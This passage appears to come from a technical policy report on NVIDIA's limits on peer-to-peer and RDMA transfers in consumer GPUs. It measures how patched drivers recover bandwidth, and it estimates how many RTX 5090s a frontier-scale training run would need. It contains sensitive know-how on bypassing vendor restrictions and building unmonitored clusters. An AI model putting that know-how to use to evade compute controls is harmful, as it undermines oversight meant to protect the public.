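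P2P also weakens one of the computer's protections. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that translates the memory addresses devices use and can block a device from memory it doesn't need. Direct copying requires all the cards to use the same physical addresses, so the owner has to turn the IOMMU off or make it pass addresses through unchanged. This matters much more on a server shared by strangers than on a laboratory's own machine.

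Other software may still apply NVIDIA's restriction after the kernel modules have been changed. *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* describes this happening with two RTX 3090s in February 2026. P2P worked with the modified driver, but one of NVIDIA's user-space libraries still listed it as unsupported on the cards. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, relied on that library, so it did not use P2P until the owner changed vLLM too.

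The patch also needs regular maintenance. According to NVIDIA, the kernel modules and the rest of the driver must be the same version, so someone has to adapt the patch for each new release that users want. Volunteers have kept doing so. The driver on the RTX 3090s in February 2026 came from a later fork by the developer aikitoria, based on version 590.48.01 of NVIDIA's driver.

Support for the RTX 5090 took longer. In March 2025, a participant in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* pointed to a modified driver that worked on the RTX 40 series but not yet on the 50 series. A system report in the same thread showed that the RTX 5090 had a 32 GB window, as large as its memory, so the card already met the main hardware requirement. By 2026, Luo and colleagues had P2P working on servers with eight RTX 5090s. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* also reports P2P working on two of the cards, though it made a language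 model run only about 2.7 per cent faster in its test.

NVIDIA had not closed this route by 2026, although it controlled both the driver and the design of the RTX 5090, which came out after the patch. It still published the source of the kernel modules, and the new card kept the large window. Shrinking the window would have reduced performance in the many games that benefit from Resizable BAR. A block in the driver was probably good enough for NVIDIA's commercial purposes, since most customers never modify a driver and a company that depends on NVIDIA's support has good reason not to. A driver block would not be enough for a government worried about a small number of determined groups.

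### What P2P gained on RTX 5090s

Luo and colleagues made the most complete measurements, comparing the two methods on their own servers. Each server had two main processors, each with four RTX 5090s attached. Besides modifying the driver, they had to change several server settings.

| Measurement | P2P off | P2P on | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way bandwidth between two cards | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s | 1.8 times |
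| Two-way bandwidth between two cards | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s | 3.5 times |
| Latency | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds | 36 times |
| All-reduce on eight cards (bus bandwidth) | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s | 1.9 times |
| All-reduce on four cards on one processor (bus bandwidth) | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s | 2.8 times |

The two-way figures matter more for training, because in a ring all-reduce every card sends to one neighbour while receiving from another. Without P2P, the total two-way speed between a pair of cards was barely higher than the one-way speed, so each direction got about 16 GB/s. With P2P, each direction got more than 55 GB/s, close to the theoretical maximum of 64 GB/s for a Gen 5 slot.

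Comparing these results with Puget's suggests that newer cards lose more bandwidth when P2P is blocked. Without P2P, Puget's RTX 4090s exchanged a combined 31 GB/s in both directions through Gen 4 slots. The RTX 5090s exchanged 32 GB/s, although their Gen 5 slots are twice as fast. The comparison is rough because the machines were different, but host staging seems to have wasted nearly all of the improvement from Gen 4 to Gen 5, most of which became available with P2P.

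The gain in all-reduce was smaller when all eight cards took part, probably because some of the data had to cross the link between the two processors. Summing the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model requires each card to send 28 GB. At the measured speeds, P2P would still cut the time this takes from 1.9 seconds to about one second. How much the extra time without P2P slows training depends on how often the cards have to sum gradients and how much they can calculate in the meantime.

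Latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, and it matters most for small transfers. At 31.5 GB/s, a card can move about 450 KB in 14.3 microseconds, so a staged transfer smaller than that takes longer to start than to move its data. Such transfers are common when several cards run one model and generate text one token at a time. The activations for one token in a model 4,096 numbers wide take up only 8 KB at two bytes per number. However, a much shorter delay between cards does not always make the whole program much faster, as the 2.7 per cent gain in *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* shows.

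These results also depend on good hardware. Luo and colleagues think that PCIe switches between the cards and the processors might raise the speed a little further, but they did not test this. They also warn that P2P can be slower than host staging on some computers. The root complex, the part of the processor that connects PCIe devices, sometimes has little capacity for passing data between them, especially in cheaper models. Heavy P2P traffic among many cards can then cause congestion, while the route through main memory stays clear. On such a machine, NVIDIA's block may not reduce performance.

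## What slower links cost inside one machine

On a server with eight RTX 5090s, NVIDIA's block on P2P nearly doubles the time an all-reduce takes. Training as a whole slows by much less, because the cards spend only part of each step exchanging data. That share depends mainly on how much computing each card does between exchanges. Developers can usually have each card do a lot, unless they split each layer across the cards.

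### Communication and computing time in one step

In data parallelism, the cards sum their gradients once per step. The time this takes is

communication time = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*/*B*

where *N* is the number of cards, *S* the size of the gradients and *B* the bus bandwidth. The first factor reflects the ring method, in which each card sends almost the full set of gradients twice, once to build up the sums and once to share the totals. NVIDIA's test tool builds the same factor into bus bandwidth so that users can compare the result with the speed of the physical link, as a reply in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains.

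The time each card needs for its calculations is roughly

computing time = 6 × *P* × *D*/*F*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens the card processes per step and *F* the number of operations it achieves per second. The 6 counts operations per weight and token. The forward pass needs a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass needs twice as many.

A model of two billion parameters has 4 GB of gradients at two bytes each, so each of eight cards has to send 7 GB. At the speeds Luo, Cui and colleagues measured on their RTX 5090s, this takes 0.47 seconds with the standard driver (14.75 GB/s) and 0.26 seconds with P2P (27.34 GB/s). Each card sustained 238 trillion operations a second while training their Puro-2B model, which was about this size. The table combines these figures, assuming the cards stop computing while they exchange gradients.

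| Tokens per card per step | Computing time | Whole step, standard driver | Whole step, P2P | Extra time without P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.21 s | 0.68 s | 0.46 s | 47% |
| 16,384 | 0.83 s | 1.30 s | 1.08 s | 20% |
| 65,536 | 3.3 s | 3.8 s | 3.6 s | 6% |
| 262,144 | 13.2 s | 13.7 s | 13.5 s | 1.6% |

With one sequence of 4,096 tokens per card, the standard driver leaves the cards idle for 70 per cent of the step. With 262,144 tokens per card, as in the first phase of the Puro-2B run, they are idle for less than 4 per cent. The true computing times are probably a little shorter than those in the table, because the 238 trillion figure comes from a real run, which included some waiting.

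Communication time and computing time both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so their ratio doesn't depend on the size of the model. On these eight cards, the two times are equal at about 9,400 tokens per card with the standard driver and 5,100 with P2P. Doubling the arithmetic speed of the cards would double both thresholds. A link cap fixed in gigabytes per second would therefore reduce performance more with each faster generation of cards.

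A similar effect shows up on single cards that keep most of the model in main memory and fetch it through the PCIe slot. In *LLMQ*, Erik Schultheis and Dan Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on an RTX 4090 and on a mid-range RTX 5060 Ti. The RTX 5060 Ti reached 70 per cent of its peak speed, compared with 61 per cent for the RTX 4090. The RTX 5060 Ti has about a third of the RTX 4090's arithmetic speed but the same PCIe bandwidth, so more of the data transfer happens while it is still calculating.

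### Larger batches and overlap

A card's memory doesn't limit how many tokens it can process per step, because the card can work through many small batches in turn, add up their gradients locally, and exchange only the total. Developers call this gradient accumulation.

The limit comes from the training process instead. Each step moves the weights along the average gradient of the batch. More examples make this average more accurate, but beyond a certain batch size the extra accuracy hardly improves the step, and the developer uses more computation for the same progress. Puro-2B used about 6.3 million tokens per step. On eight cards, each would get 786,432 tokens, and blocking P2P would lengthen the step by only about half a per cent. On 1,536 cards, each would get a single sequence, as in the first row of the table. Because batch size is limited, slow links delay training much more on large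 clusters than on a single machine.

Fine-tuning often uses smaller batches. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with 32,768 tokens per step, which would also be only 4,096 tokens per card if split across eight cards. But the job took about half an hour on one RTX 4090, so there was little need for more cards.

Software can also hide communication by overlapping it with computing. The backward pass produces the gradients of the last layer first, so a card can send those while it is still working on earlier layers. With gradient accumulation, this is possible only during the final small batch, because the totals aren't complete until then. If that batch has two sequences, its backward pass takes about 0.28 seconds in the example above. The 0.26 seconds of communication with P2P would just fit into this time, while the standard driver would leave about 0.2 seconds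 that can't be hidden, or 1.5 per cent of a 13-second step. In practice the overlap is less complete, partly because the gradients of the first layer aren't ready until the pass ends.

Overlap matters even more for software that streams the model through the card. When Yuan and colleagues switched overlap off in MegaTrain, speed fell 31 per cent, from 266 to 183 trillion operations a second. They tested this on a GH200, a data-centre chip whose link to main memory is about seven times as fast as PCIe Gen 5.

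### Measurements with several consumer cards

In an early comparison, *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested servers with eight RTX 3090s and found that turning NVLink on improved training performance by around 10 per cent. They trained Llama 2 models on texts of only 350 tokens, at first with one text per card in each step, so the cards had very little to compute between exchanges of data.

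Their detailed results vary widely. With the weights sliced across the cards and activations recomputed, NVLink sped up a 7-billion-parameter model by 20 per cent with one text per card, but by only 6 per cent with 16. The formulas predict this pattern. With weights compressed to four bits, however, the gain rose from 17 to 27 per cent as the batch grew from one text to the largest that fitted. For LoRA fine-tuning, which exchanges gradients only for a small set of added weights, the gain was about 4 per cent.

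These gains are small given that the bridge's rated speed is nearly twice that of the slot, and host staging slows the slot further. They are probably small because each bridge joins only two cards. In a ring of eight, data still has to cross PCIe between pairs, and the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole ring. The benchmark therefore gives little idea of what a fast link among all eight cards would have achieved.

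In more recent results for several cards, from December 2025, Schultheis and Alistarh show how much depends on software. They compared a workstation containing four RTX 4090s, on which P2P was unavailable, to one containing four L40S cards, a professional model that supports P2P. Neither card has NVLink. Both machines trained a 14-billion-parameter model with about 500,000 tokens per step, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic.

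With NVIDIA's standard NCCL library, the RTX 4090s processed 4,300 tokens a second and the L40S cards 9,500. Schultheis and Alistarh noticed that NCCL used little of the bandwidth of the RTX 4090s' slots. They replaced its routines with plain memory copies, which can run on a GPU's copy engines, circuits that move data without using the processors that do the arithmetic. Training can therefore continue during the transfer.

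Copy engines can't add numbers, which an all-reduce requires, so LLMQ has them bring in the other cards' gradients for the layer just finished while the processors compute the next layer's gradients. The processors add up the transferred gradients afterwards. This raised the RTX 4090s' speed by 81 per cent, to 7,800 tokens a second, but the L40S cards' speed by only 4 per cent. So most of the slowdown that seemed to come from host staging came from the way the standard library handled it, and better software recovered the lost speed without a modified driver.

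Since the weights have to pass through main memory to get from one card to another, LLMQ also keeps a copy there. After each update, the cards send their new weights to main memory once, and every card can then read them from there for all the small batches in the next step.

*RoundPipe*, the training software that Luo, Gao and colleagues released in April 2026, avoids direct exchanges between cards by keeping the whole model in main memory. One card loads a few layers, runs several small batches through them, and returns the activations to main memory. The next card loads the following layers and continues from those activations. In an ordinary pipeline, each card keeps the same layers throughout, so the others wait for the card with the most work. RoundPipe can divide the layers more evenly because any card can run any layer.

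This works if each card spends at least as long computing as it takes to load its next layers. On an RTX 4090, the slot can deliver 16 billion two-byte weights a second, and the forward pass uses each weight in two operations per token. At the card's peak of 165 trillion operations a second, about 5,200 tokens are enough to keep it busy while the next weights arrive. The smallest batch that Luo, Gao and colleagues considered for eight cards, eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, has about three times as many. That batch would still be large enough if a cap halved the slot's speed.

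Luo, Gao and colleagues tested RoundPipe on eight RTX 4090s, with models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software on the same server. Communication that did not overlap with computation took up less than 1 per cent of the running time, and speed grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, from one to eight.

They also compared the RTX 4090s with eight A800s, a version of NVIDIA's A100 data-centre card made for the Chinese market. Each A800 had 80 GB of memory and an NVLink connection of 200 GB/s each way, compared with 32 GB/s for the RTX 4090s' slots. For every model, the RTX 4090s with RoundPipe reached at least 76 per cent of the speed of the best existing software on the A800s. This understates the difference in hardware, because on the A800s RoundPipe ran up to 1.47 times as fast as that software. But the A800 also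 has nearly twice the peak arithmetic speed, so slow links can't explain all of the gap. The RTX 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour to rent, compared with $8.16 for the A800 server, and trained every model at a lower cost per token.

Blocking P2P does not affect this kind of training. A cap would have to slow the slot itself, which games also use to load data.

### Slow links and small memory

Consumer cards have both slower links and less memory than data-centre cards, so the effects of limited memory can easily be mistaken for those of slow links. Schultheis and Alistarh trained the same models on one RTX 4090 and on four, which helps to separate the two. A single card has no other card to communicate with, so slow links between cards can't explain any speed it loses.

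| Model size | Tokens/s, one card | Tokens/s, four cards | Share of perfect scaling | Share of peak speed, one card | Share of peak speed, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20,000 | 71,000 | 89% | 69% | 60% |
| 3 billion | 10,600 | 38,000 | 90% | 68% | 61% |
| 7 billion | 4,300 | 16,500 | 96% | 61% | 58% |
| 14 billion | 2,000 | 7,800 | 98% | 55% | 54% |

Four cards together ran 2 to 11 per cent below the ideal speed, with the smallest loss for the largest models. Going from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a single card had a larger effect, reducing speed from 69 to 55 per cent of peak. The card's small memory is probably the main reason, because with the 14-billion-parameter model it must keep nearly everything in main memory and calculate many activations twice. Optimiser updates also take more time with the larger model.

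Yuan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090, which has 24 GB of memory. The card ran at 30 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of its peak. An RTX A6000, with twice the memory and a similar peak, reached 57 trillion. The extra memory let it process nine sequences at a time instead of three, but its slot was also twice as fast, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

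Small memory and slow links do the most harm in combination. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, eight A800s were 42 times as fast as eight RTX 4090s when the software split a 7-billion-parameter model across the cards. Each RTX 4090 had to fetch the missing weights over PCIe to process just one 350-token text. Compressing the weights to four bits let the whole model fit on every card and reduced the A800s' lead to 2.2 times, close to the difference in peak arithmetic speed. Neither weakness alone would have produced the 42-fold gap. Larger batches and software that uses main memory well have since removed most of the gap.

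### Why splitting each layer suffers most

Larger batches don't help with tensor parallelism, in which several cards share the calculations of every layer, because the cards exchange activations. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas in which the size of the activations grows in proportion to the number of tokens the cards process, while the size of the gradients doesn't depend on it. Doubling the tokens therefore doubles both the traffic and the computing, so the ratio between them stays the same.

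Eight RTX 5090s processing one 4,096-token sequence in an 8-billion-parameter model would spend about five times as long communicating as computing with the standard driver, and nearly three times as long with P2P. The cards have to sum about 4.3 GB of activations, so each card sends 7.5 GB. At the bus bandwidths Luo, Cui and colleagues measured, this takes 0.51 seconds with the standard driver and 0.27 seconds with P2P, while the calculations take 0.10 seconds. At the full rated speed of an H200's NVLink, the same exchange would take 0.017 seconds.

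Overlapping tensor-parallel traffic with computing is hard but possible. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a method that cuts the data into pieces so that copy engines can send one piece over NVLink while the processors work on another. In a test on one node, the version without overlap took 1.57 times as long. But even with perfect overlap, the total time can't be shorter than the slower of the two activities. In the RTX 5090 example, perfect overlap would hide the 0.10 seconds of computing but leave the 0.51 seconds of communication.

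Luo, Gao and colleagues tested tensor-parallel software on RTX 4090s and described its speed over PCIe as impractical. The software divides activations among the cards, so it could handle much longer texts than most of its competitors, but RoundPipe handled similar lengths for the smallest model by moving activations to main memory. A developer with slow links can therefore give up tensor parallelism without losing much if the model fits in one server's main memory. RoundPipe needed at least 650 GB of main memory for full training of a 32-billion-parameter model, so much larger models would need another approach.

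### Running a model on two cards

Tensor parallelism is more attractive for running a model than for training one. In a pipeline, a single user's request passes through the cards one after another, so extra cards add memory but don't speed up the answer. With tensor parallelism, all the cards work on each token at once.

*Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* tests how much P2P helps in this case. Two RTX 5090s with a modified driver ran a 27-billion-parameter model, split between them by tensor parallelism, in the program vLLM. The tester changed only the setting that lets NCCL use P2P, and measured speed at nine combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. P2P raised the speed in eight of them, by up to 4.7 per cent, and lowered it by 1.9 per cent in the ninth. The average gain across all nine was 2.7 per cent.

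The tester ran each combination only once per setting, so differences this small could be chance. In an earlier test on the same machine, with repeated runs of a coding task, P2P made the model 5 to 7 per cent slower. Together, the two results suggest that P2P makes little difference to this use, even though it raised the bandwidth between the two cards about sevenfold, from 1.9 to 14.1 GB/s. They don't settle whether it helps or harms.

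Part of the explanation is that the messages are tiny when a model generates text. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) estimates how long an all-reduce takes by adding a fixed startup time to the formula above, and finds that this fits both NVLink and PCIe. In an example from *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) with four RTX A5000 workstation cards, sending 8 KB at 32 GB/s takes about 0.26 microseconds, but starting the operation takes about 5 microseconds. By this estimate, a link twice as fast would shorten each all-reduce by only 2.5 per cent.

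Each card also has to read its half of the model from its own memory for every step of generation. At one byte per weight, that is 13.5 GB, which takes 7.5 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 however fast the link is.

Communication takes up more of the running time when more cards share the model. *SiFAR* (2026) measured this by removing the all-reduces from a highly optimised program, which ruins the model's answers but shows how long the exchanges take. Without them, an 8-billion-parameter model ran 18 per cent faster on two GPUs and 43 per cent faster on eight. A perfect link could not have sped up that system by more than this.

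When a model reads a long prompt, it processes thousands of tokens at once, so the messages between GPUs become large. According to *Echo* (2026), an 80-layer model needs 160 all-reduces for one forward pass, and on GPUs with slow links these can take more than half of the time spent on the prompt. A cap on link speed would therefore delay the start of an answer to a long prompt more than it would slow the words that follow. Here too, software could recover some of the loss by sending activations as 4-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers most systems still use. This would make the same link nearly four times as fast in effect, but without additional training it makes the model measurably less accurate.

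## Clusters built from consumer cards

NVIDIA's limits on GeForce cards mostly affect how cards in the same computer exchange data, but they also slow traffic between the computers in a cluster, which large training runs need. Even so, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained a model from scratch in 2026 on 12 servers full of RTX 5090s. They had modified NVIDIA's driver, but the limits would have made little difference even if they hadn't. A frontier-scale run would be much harder, mainly because the cards have little memory and each server has few network adapters.

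### How data leaves a node

When a card in one server sends gradients to a card in another, the data goes through the first card's PCIe slot to a network adapter, through cables and switches to the other server's adapter, and through that server's PCIe slot to the second card. This route doesn't use NVLink, so a card without it can still join a cluster.

NVIDIA's block on GPUDirect RDMA does affect the route, because the data then has to pass through main memory in both servers.

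Luo, Cui and colleagues measured how much the block on GPUDirect RDMA slows communication between cards, using three servers with eight RTX 5090s each. An all-reduce across the 24 cards ran at a bus bandwidth of 8.87 GB/s without GPUDirect RDMA and 19.93 GB/s with it. They removed the block with a small change to the driver's compiled code, but did not publish the details because of NVIDIA's licence.

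Even the faster result is only 40 per cent of the network adapter's rated 50 GB/s. Each server had two main processors but only one adapter, so half of the cards had to reach it over the link between the processors. The researchers expect that an adapter on each processor would increase the gain from GPUDirect RDMA.

### The Puro-2B run

The Tsinghua group used the cluster to train Puro-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They chose RTX 5090s partly for their price and partly because "policy and cost constraints" kept them from getting NVIDIA's data-centre chips of the same generation, such as the GB200.

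The group ran the first phase on three servers and the second on 12, when Yanfu Investments provided more computing. The time per step in the table is calculated from the reported running times and the batch size of about 6.3 million tokens.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Running time | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Card-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 |
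| Copies of the model | 12 | 24 |
| Cards per copy | 2 | 4 |
| Time per step | 12.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Operations per second per card | 238 trillion | 192 trillion |
| Computing cost | $1,840 | $5,050 |

The researchers arranged the work to suit slow links. They avoided tensor parallelism and split each copy of the model across a pipeline of two cards, later four, placed close together in the same server. Activations therefore never had to cross the network, which carried only the gradients and updated weights that the copies share once per step.

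The cards also used 8-bit arithmetic for 72 per cent of the operations. With this mix, each card's peak is about 327 trillion operations a second. The 24 cards reached 73 per cent of that peak, and the 96 cards about 59 per cent.

Luo, Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to the time spent combining gradients. At 19.93 GB/s, summing 4 GB of gradients takes about 0.4 seconds, which is 3 per cent of the longer step but 10 per cent of the shorter one. Longer pipelines probably contributed too. In a simple pipeline, the cards are idle for 1.5 per cent of the time with two cards and 64 small batches per step, but 8.6 per cent with four cards and 32 small batches. Together, the two effects would reduce speed by about 14 per cent, compared with the measured drop of 19 per cent.

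The researchers write that the same recipe runs on NVIDIA's standard driver, with lower bandwidth between servers. Their description of the hardware doesn't include a training speed for this case, but the all-reduce figures allow a rough estimate. Without GPUDirect RDMA, summing the gradients would take about half a second longer per step. If the bandwidth stayed the same on 96 cards, this would add nearly 4 per cent to the length of the first phase and 12 per cent to the second. The whole run would take about 19 days instead of 17.6 and cost roughly $700 more.

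This estimate could be too high, since software can run some of the exchange while the cards compute. It could also be too low, because the standard driver also blocks P2P and some software sends gradients at four bytes per number instead of two. But even if the true delay were twice as long, the group could still have trained Puro-2B in about three weeks without modifying the driver.

They could also have done the training without a network. At the speed of the first phase, a single server with eight cards would need about 102 days for it. A cap on links between servers would delay a project of this size by a few months but not prevent it.

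### What the $6,900 covers

The $6,900 price covers only the card time for the final run. It excludes storage, the InfiniBand network, data collection and preparation, the small trial models used to choose the data, failed runs, evaluation, later fine-tuning and the researchers' work.

The hourly price of 31 cents also depends on keeping the cards busy for the five years over which Luo, Cui and colleagues spread their costs. That price works out to $1,763 a month for a server with eight cards, or about $1.3 million to own and run 12 servers for five years. A group that already has such a cluster, or can borrow one, can train a model like Puro-2B very cheaply, but a group starting from nothing would need far more than $6,900.

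The result was a good small model by the standards of 2024. Puro-2B averaged 57.8 per cent on 15 benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and 60.7 for its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-1.7B, a later model of similar size, scored 65.3. The run shows that a consumer cluster can train a language model from scratch, but the model it produced is far from the frontier.

### Earlier clusters without fast links

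Researchers had trained models on inexpensive nodes joined by a fast network before Puro-2B. The university cluster in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on academic budgets, included nodes with eight RTX 3090s each, connected by InfiniBand at 200 to 400 gigabits a second.

*MEPipe*, a method that a Tsinghua laboratory presented in 2025, trained Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s. It cuts each text into slices and sends them through the pipeline one at a time, so the cards store fewer activations. It also splits up the calculation of weight gradients, so that cards can do some of it when they would otherwise be idle. The method made training 1.35 times as fast on average, and up to 1.68 times. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the cards reached 35 per cent of their peak speed, and training was 2.5 times as cost-effective as on clusters of A100s.

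That 35 per cent is less than half of what Puro-2B achieved on 24 cards. The comparison is loose because the cards, software and number formats differ. But a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 208 GB for its training state, almost nine times the memory of an RTX 4090, so its developers must split it across many more cards than the Tsinghua group did with Puro-2B.

The largest cluster of this kind, Fire-Flyer 2, used data-centre cards. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it in 2021 with 10,000 A100s, in the version that fits an ordinary PCIe slot. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes about 1,250 nodes, each with eight cards and a single 200-gigabit network adapter. NVIDIA's A100 server, the DGX-A100, has nine such adapters and connects all eight cards by NVLink.

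Each node of the simpler design cost 60 per cent as much as a DGX-A100 and drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200. The network needed 122 switches instead of 1,320 because it had far fewer adapters to connect. The company estimated that the whole cluster cost half as much as one built from DGX-A100s.

DeepSeek reports 83 per cent of the DGX-A100's performance, but this figure comes from a matrix multiplication test, which mainly measures each card's arithmetic and is a poor guide to how much slow links delay a real training run. The software the company wrote to cope with those links is more useful evidence. Its HFReduce program sums gradients on the CPUs while the GPUs continue computing, and it outperformed NVIDIA's standard communication library on these nodes. Because HFReduce does the sums in main memory, it should not depend on P2P between cards.

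Fire-Flyer 2 suited the models DeepSeek had in mind in 2021, many of which had fewer than a billion parameters. When large language models became important, the company added NVLink bridges between pairs of cards, which the original design had left room for. An and colleagues propose giving each node in DeepSeek's next PCIe cluster several network adapters, to train mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so cards that hold different experts must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek's experience suggests that slow links become a greater handicap as models grow.

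### How many cards a frontier run would need

The Puro-2B run took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. California's threshold for frontier models, 10^26 operations, is about 6,000 times as high. At 192 trillion operations a second per card, the speed of Puro-2B's second phase, the number of cards needed to reach it in 90 days is

10^26 / (192 × 10^12 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 67,000

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. (The lower figure of 53,000 cards, given earlier, assumed the speed of the first phase and a slightly longer run of a quarter of a year, or about 91 days.) They would fill nearly 8,400 servers with eight cards each.

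At 31 cents an hour, the card time would cost about $45 million. Buying the servers and running them for five years would cost nearly $900 million, not counting the network. A large company or a government could afford either. Luo, Cui and colleagues calculate that an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H200. A consumer cluster would therefore keep its price advantage until its utilisation fell to a little over a third of the H200's.

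Electricity is a larger drawback. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so 67,000 of them would need 39 megawatts, not counting the processors, network and cooling. The cards use almost four times as much power as H200s with the same total peak arithmetic performance. A cluster this large would probably be hard to hide, no matter how its cards communicate.

These figures all assume that each card would work as fast in a group of 67,000 as it did in a group of 96. That is very optimistic, so the number of cards is best read as a minimum.

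### Why a larger model would run more slowly

The group trained Puro-2B on about 700 tokens per parameter, although about 20 is usually estimated to be the most efficient use of computing. They chose a small model and a large amount of text partly because of the RTX 5090's limited memory and communication speed. A developer with consumer cards can do the same at larger scales, but the model will be less capable than a larger one trained efficiently with the same amount of computing.

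The table shows what the two ratios imply for larger training runs. It uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The memory figure leaves out activations, and the table applies to dense models, not mixtures of experts.

| Operations | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Memory | RTX 5090s to hold one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
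| 10^25 | 700 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 0.8 TB | 25 |
| 10^25 | 20 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 4.6 TB | 145 |
| 10^26 | 700 | 154 billion | 108 trillion | 2.5 TB | 78 |
| 10^26 | 20 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 14.6 TB | 457 |

A copy of Puro-2B fitted within one server, so its pipeline never crossed the network. Every model in the table would need several servers per copy, and the 913-billion-parameter model would need 57. A pipeline alone could not divide that model, because a single layer would be too large for one card. If the model had 100 layers, each would need 146 GB, or five cards. The developer would then have to split each layer across cards with tensor parallelism, or have each card repeatedly fetch slices of the weights from other cards.

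Tensor parallelism is somewhat less wasteful in very large models, because a layer four times as wide requires 16 times as much arithmetic but sends only four times as much data. In the earlier figures for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 5090s, communication took nearly three times as long as computing, even with P2P. In a model four times as wide, it would take about two-thirds as long as computing, which is still a large overhead. Without P2P, communication would again take longer than computing.

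Another option is to keep the model in main memory, as Luo, Gao and colleagues did with RoundPipe. Their largest fully trained model needed about 20 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the 913-billion-parameter model would need about 18 TB, or the main memory of 23 servers like theirs, each with 800 GB available. They tested RoundPipe only within a single machine, so its speed across many servers is unknown.

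The network adapter could be an even tighter limit. In the Puro-2B run, the cards in a server held copies of the same small model, and the adapter had to send about 8 GB per step. When the cards in a server hold different parts of a large model, each card has its own gradients to sum with those of its counterparts in other servers, and all of these gradients must pass through the same adapter.

If each copy of the 154-billion-parameter model were spread over ten servers, each server would hold 15.4 billion parameters and 31 GB of gradients, and its adapter would send about 62 GB per step. This would take 3.1 seconds at the 20 GB/s measured with GPUDirect RDMA. If 67,000 cards shared a batch the size of Puro-2B's, computing each step would take less than half a second, so the cards would spend most of their time waiting.

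Larger batches would reduce the share of each step spent on communication. To limit that share to a fifth without overlapping communication and computation, the developer would need a batch of about 170 million tokens, 27 times as large as Puro-2B's. With the standard driver's 8.87 GB/s, the batch would have to be nearly 390 million tokens. Batches that large may well be past the point where extra examples improve each step much. A server with eight adapters, one per card, would need a far smaller batch, but each adapter takes up a slot and adds to the cost of the network. Exchanging gradients less often would also reduce the time spent on communication.

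Spreading the optimiser's memory across copies of the model, as Luo, Cui and colleagues did, would let each copy fit on fewer cards. But each server would then hold a larger part of the model and have more gradients to send. The group writes that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for communication and memory.

Equipment failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. In ordinary data-parallel training, every card waits for the others at the end of each step, so one broken server can stop the whole run. At an assumed rate of one failure per server per year, a cluster of 12 servers would lose one a month, while a cluster of 8,400 would lose about one an hour. An and colleagues, whose cluster had 1,250 nodes, describe hardware failures as common in training and built tools to detect them and restart jobs from saved progress.

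### How much computing frontier models need

The threshold of 10^26 operations now looks high as a measure of frontier training. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's statement as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports a clarification that the totals include training done after the first, main stage.

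Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The statement doesn't cover every model. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting it. He guessed that one version of Fable had taken three times as much, and that newer training methods might now achieve the same result with a third of the computation. By the simple calculation above, that would cut the number of consumer cards needed for 90 days of training from about 200,000 to 67,000.

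In backslashN's view, the news weakens proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may be enough to train dangerous models. The same concern applies to a link cap designed to stop only very large groups of cards. However, IT之家 reports that Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than most other developers. A group with a warehouse of gaming cards would need similarly efficient methods to get comparable results from the same amount of computing.

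A training run of 10^25 operations would take 6,700 RTX 5090s 90 days at Puro-2B's second-phase speed, and the card time would cost about $4.5 million. The cards would fill about 840 servers, fewer than DeepSeek used in Fire-Flyer 2. At 700 tokens per parameter, the model would have 49 billion parameters, and a copy would fit on four servers. Keeping communication to a fifth of each step would require a batch of about 43 million tokens, seven times Puro-2B's. Nobody in these studies has trained a model that large on consumer cards. NVIDIA's existing limits would make such a run slower and more expensive but would not rule it out.

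## Training and other work that needs little communication

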